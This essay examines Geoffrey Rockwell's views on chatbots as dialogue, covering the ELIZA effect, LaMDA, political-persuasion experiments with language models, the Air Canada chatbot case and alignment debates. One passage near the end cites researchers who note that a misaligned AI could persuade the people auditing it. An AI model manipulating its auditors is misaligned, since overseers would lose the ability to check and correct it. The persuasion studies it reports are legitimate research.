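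Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and Anthropic says more intensive post-training might make assistants less like characters. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to quasi-agents rather than fictional characters. These quasi-agents have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and each is tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

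### Rockwell's definition in three cases

Rockwell's book is about characters who speak while their authors stay out of sight, so the character view makes chatbots similar to what he has already studied. But he doesn't apply his 2003 definition to chatbots in the interview or in his essay. In The Conversation he uses "dialogue" more loosely, for any typed exchange with a machine. The applications of the definition that follow are therefore not his, and he might reject them.

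Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether to lend his brother money again. It asks what happened to the last loan, and they discuss it for twenty minutes. Denis would call this a conversation. It isn't a dialogue in Rockwell's sense, because nobody was meant to overhear it and nobody arranged it as a whole. The developers shaped the Assistant in advance, but they didn't plan this exchange, and the man didn't know where it would go. The same talk with a friend wouldn't be a dialogue either, for the same reasons, so ChatGPT's lack of understanding isn't what rules it out. If the man sent the transcript to his sister, it would have an audience, but still nobody would have arranged it as a whole.

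A transcript that a student edits for readers fits much better. She chooses the chatbot's role, cuts the digressions and decides where to stop, so she is the author as well as one of the speakers. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that people can edit, copy and merge transcripts, and have a different model continue the result. This gives the student almost as much control as a playwright has. If she rewrites the chatbot's lines, the text is no longer an accurate record, but it can still be a dialogue, as Plato's works are even though they aren't transcripts.

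*Language Writ Large* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is a long paper in the form of a dialogue with ChatGPT. In an exchange he posted online while preparing a talk on the same subject, Harnad told ChatGPT that his answer to whether such models understand would be "no, but". He can consistently deny that ChatGPT understands and still arrange its replies for others to read, because readers can weigh an argument without crediting its speaker with a mind, as they do when they read Euthyphro's definitions. Live questioning depends more on the partner, since a chatbot that misreads an answer will ask a useless next question, but even then the person answering needs a good question more than a partner with a mind.

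ChatGPT replied that Harnad's view was in line with current thinking in cognitive science. This agreement is a weakness under Rockwell's definition, which calls for *diverse* voices, because it gives readers little to judge between.

The same problem can arise when one model writes all the voices, as when someone asks for a debate between a surgeon and a hospital chaplain about whether to tell a patient that he is dying. Such a debate can still be a dialogue, since Plato wrote every line of the *Euthyphro*. Models can also keep characters' aims separate. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a Claude model that had only been pre-trained continued a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model had David write her a lukewarm one.

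Using a separate model for each voice doesn't guarantee different views. In *Is anyone paying attention?*, Richard Coyne copied messages back and forth between ChatGPT and Claude and found that they "agreed on everything". He had started both with the same warning about AI, so this is weak evidence about chatbots in general. One model instructed to make the surgeon and the chaplain disagree might well produce more varied views.

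It is less clear who the author of that debate would be. The user chose the subject and the speakers, but the model determined which speaker would argue badly. If an author must intend readers to judge between the speakers, the user could become the author by rejecting drafts and revising the best one, much as the student does with her transcript. If a well-arranged text is enough, the model might count as the author. It would then be more fully absent from the text than Hume is from his dialogue, where readers still argue about whether Philo speaks for him. Readers of the debate could ask why the chaplain got the better lines, but the model might have no opinion for them to discover.

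## Attributing minds to chatbots, persuasion and responsibility

In his 2023 interview with Amii, Rockwell said that people "have evolved to attribute intelligence where it isn't necessarily there". Fyshe added that conversation is the main trigger, because people who encounter a dialogue with certain features project intelligence onto whatever produced it, and Rockwell agreed entirely. Neither offered evidence that evolution is responsible. The habit could also come from a lifetime of talking only to people, though the practical problem would be the same.

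This habit is known as the ELIZA effect. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum's program, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who described it in 1995 as reading far more understanding than is warranted into words that computers string together.

### ELIZA, Duplex and LaMDA

Rockwell's example was Weizenbaum's secretary, who "apparently" found her exchange with ELIZA so personal that she wanted Weizenbaum out of the room. The story comes from Weizenbaum, who says in a recording on the podcast 99% Invisible that he had asked her to try the program and was looking over her shoulder to check that it worked. After two or three exchanges, she turned and asked whether he would mind leaving.

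Two or three exchanges hardly make a very personal conversation, though she may have been about to start one. Her request is also weak evidence that she thought the program understood her. ELIZA's conversations were printed on paper, and *The Limits of Computation* quotes a comparison of such a printout to a diary. People hide their diaries from their employers without thinking that a diary understands them. Weizenbaum's wider report is better evidence, though it too was one man's observation and not an experiment. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program and how readily they treated it as a person.

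In his essay for The Conversation, Rockwell correctly recalls that in 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, unveiled Duplex, a voice assistant that booked a hair appointment without identifying itself as an AI. In the recording, a voice with human-sounding hesitations asks for a woman's haircut "for a client" and settles on ten o'clock on 3 May. The receptionist took the caller for a person because it sounded like one and nobody had told her otherwise, so a single sentence of disclosure would have corrected her. Disclosure does not prevent the ELIZA effect, in which people know that they are talking to a program and credit it with understanding anyway.

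Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had conversations with LaMDA, a language model that Google had built for dialogue, which convinced him that it might be sentient and deserve ethical consideration. Rockwell quotes him as saying that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have thought it was a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022, citing its confidentiality rules, and The Washington Post published his story on 11 June. Rockwell writes that the leave came when Lemoine went public. This reverses the order if he means the press story, but he may mean that Lemoine had already taken his concerns outside the company. The essay treats Lemoine's reaction as unsurprising and doesn't say whether he was wrong. His case raises a doubt about Rockwell's main remedy, AI literacy, since an engineer who worked on such systems presumably had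 more of it than most people ever will.

### Micro-targeting dialogue

Fyshe worried that ChatGPT could convince people of things that aren't true. Rockwell agreed, and compared the danger to Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The firm claimed it could tailor advertisements to voters' personalities. Rockwell said that it was "trying" to do this, which is suitably cautious, since Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard and that people inside the company had doubted their accuracy. Rockwell feared that "micro-targeting dialogue" would be more convincing than targeted advertising, and perhaps better at manipulating people.

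This fear combines the claims that conversation persuades better than a fixed message and that tailoring the conversation to the individual makes it more persuasive still. Later experiments strongly support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. Over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

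Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models information about the person they were talking to, including the person's opinion and reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age, gender and political party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

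An earlier experiment seemed to show a larger benefit from personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents six personal details about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with these details was clearly more persuasive than human opponents, and the paper reported that it was also more persuasive than GPT-4 without them. But an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) explained that the second comparison contained a calculation error. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The estimate is still large but very uncertain, so the experiment does not settle whether personalisation makes GPT-4 more persuasive.

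Neither experiment used personality profiles, as Cambridge Analytica said it could. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, but the study used messages, not conversations. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) finds the evidence on tailoring mixed overall.

A chatbot also adapts to its user without a profile. If a woman says she opposes rent controls because her brother is a landlord, she has given the chatbot the information it needs to tailor its answer to her. Some of what Rockwell feared may therefore be part of the ordinary advantage that conversation has over a fixed message. It is hard to say how much, because the conversations also gave people more to read than the 200-word messages did.

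AI seems to persuade mostly through the amount of information it gives. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

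Participants rated the slower AI as more human-like but were less persuaded by it, which is evidence against a simple link from the ELIZA effect to manipulation. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time, so its success didn't depend on passing for a person. But the slower AI also left people feeling less understood, which may partly explain why it was less persuasive.

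Fyshe's worry about untrue claims has held up better. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The false claims look more like a by-product than a technique, because explicitly telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' impression that the speaker had lied or made things up.

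Instructing a chatbot to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that such instructions made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. Chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state college fees, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5.

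It may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. In the larger of their two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. Arguing from information about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies they tried. The approach that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and they didn't test personalisation, so targeting might matter more for actions than for opinions.

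How much political chatbots change opinions outside an experiment depends on how many people will talk to them and how often. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of American campaigns were using chatbots to text voters, in some cases to change their minds. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that the bots also collect information on what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. This is very close to what Rockwell described. One firm told Javaid that it had sent two and a half million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. Campaigns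 in California and North Dakota have to disclose the bot in their first message. Disclosure would prevent a mistake like the Duplex receptionist's, but the experiments give little reason to think it would make the bots' arguments less persuasive.

### Who answers for a chatbot

Rockwell addressed responsibility in an abstract for the *International Conference on Digital Humanities and AI*, held at IIT (ISM) Dhanbad in India from 31 January to 1 February 2025. His talk, "Responsible AI and the Digital Humanities", was to begin with a passenger who relied on what Air Canada's chatbot had told him. Responsible AI is an approach to ethics concerned with who must answer for what a system does and how others can hold them to account. Rockwell planned to discuss how governments such as Canada's are putting it into practice and what philosophers say about moral responsibility. He asks in the abstract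 who was responsible for the chatbot but doesn't give his answer there.

*Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (Bridges, 2024) describes Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada over a bereavement fare. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's reply, he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid the full fare, flew between Vancouver and Toronto, and claimed the reduction in time. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

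On 14 February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care that the information it gave its customer was accurate, and he had reasonably relied on what he read. His claim was for less than $1,000, and the tribunal awarded him the difference between the fares.

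Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The law firm WeirFoulds quotes the well-known version of this defence, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". According to Bridges, this was how the tribunal interpreted the airline's argument. The tribunal rejected the defence because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on the site.

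The defence shows how a company can gain from treating a chatbot as an agent. Air Canada chose to have the program answer customers, and saved the cost of having staff do it. If the program were responsible for its own mistakes, the customer could only bring a claim against something that has no money and that no court can summon. Employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work, so even a human employee wouldn't normally give the company this protection. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that nobody would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", which would leave people with no basis for challenging it.

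Moffatt doesn't seem to have attributed a mind to the chatbot. The tribunal found that both sides implicitly accepted he hadn't been chatting with an employee. He trusted an airline's website about the airline's own fares. More AI literacy might have helped him avoid the problem, but the tribunal rightly didn't require it of him. We can also learn little from the case about language models in particular, because Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of program it had used.

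Responsibility would have been harder to settle if the airline had bought the chatbot from another company. Bridges notes that Air Canada could then have tried to recover the money from the supplier, which would presumably have blamed the way the airline had trained the program. Ontario's courts hadn't yet decided whether such a supplier owes any duty to its customers' customers.

### Present harms and superintelligence

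In the 2023 interview, Rockwell was most worried about uses of AI that people don't see, such as a government office or a bank using it to decide someone's credit score. He also mentioned the biases that models absorb from their training data, and wanted transparency and accountability. He had these concerns before ChatGPT, and argued in a 2021 webinar, *The Ethics of Datafication and AI*, that the choice of training data matters for avoiding bias and that humanities scholars could help with it.

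These uses pose a different problem from persuasive chatbots. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may never learn that a model was involved. Unlike Moffatt, who had a screenshot of the chat, she has no conversation to be sceptical about, so she needs the bank to explain how it decided, and she needs someone to appeal to.

Rockwell contrasted these problems with alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI system pursue what people want. He disagreed with people who saw large language models as a sign that artificial general intelligence, and then superintelligence, was very close. He tended not to think that aligning a superintelligence was the ethical problem people faced at the time.

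That view was reasonable in 2023, but progress since then has made it harder to defend. Chen and colleagues report that the best accuracy on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% in June 2024 to 41% in December 2025. By November 2025, the leading model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person almost five hours. Models have advanced much further in the year since. Rockwell gave no date, so this progress doesn't prove him wrong, but it weakens the case for leaving alignment until later.

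Others reply that people can attend to both present and future risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. However, the study measured public concern, which is less limited than research money or legislators' time.

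Still, much of the work overlaps. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, so their experiments apply to both campaign texts and the control of much more capable systems. A bank's regulator and an AI company's safety team both need ways to find out why a model made a particular decision.

### Against the chatbot format

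Rockwell proposed making good use of chatbots, but Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that the format itself does harm and would prefer developers to build fewer of them. A search engine returns a list of sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one confident answer without showing the alternatives. Cooperative question and answer also makes it less obvious that the user can contest a reply. The researchers recommend more tools for particular tasks, and point to earlier AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has no conversational interface.

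This is nearly the reverse of Rockwell's case for dialogue, which rests on the chance to answer back. Smithson and Zweber's students argued with ChatGPT, but their teachers had told them to, and most users have no such instructions. The criticism is less convincing as an objection to conversation itself, because a search page that puts a single AI-written summary at the top has the same fault without any conversation, and a chatbot could offer several competing answers.

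*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) takes up that possibility. It proposes interfaces with several personas that deliberate, and draws on art, games and participatory simulations, where more than one voice is normal. Such an interface would be closer to Rockwell's "unity of diverse voices" than ChatGPT is, provided the voices really disagreed. But the proposal is a research agenda that leaves testing to later work.

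Other critics object to chatbots pretending to be people. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a chatbot's interface design, as well as its language, encourages people to see it as human. Its alternatives range from interfaces that show how the system works to deliberately uncanny ones that make the user uncomfortable. Gleick goes further in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* and considers it deceptive for a program to say "I" at all.

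Gleick's main example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who spent hours talking to Anthropic's Claude in 2026 and gave it the text of a novel he was writing. He found its response so sensitive that he told Claude it was conscious, whether or not it knew this. Claude had told him that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. Gleick sees this as another case of the ELIZA effect, this time in someone who knows the philosophical literature on consciousness.

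Dawkins's impression is poor evidence that a chatbot is conscious. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment in which personalisation made users more likely to regard an AI as a friend and as conscious, although remembering someone's earlier chats has no obvious bearing on whether a system is conscious. The ELIZA effect leads people to see a mind in a fluent program whether or not it has one, so it weakens their testimony but doesn't show that the program has no mind.

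Some philosophers and AI researchers consider the question open. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally, and that companies should start assessing their systems for this. Rockwell's remark that intelligence "isn't necessarily there" is compatible with this view, although he was not talking about consciousness. Gleick's charge of deception depends on the assumption that "I" refers to nobody. If that is uncertain, a chatbot that flatly denied having any inner life could mislead people too.
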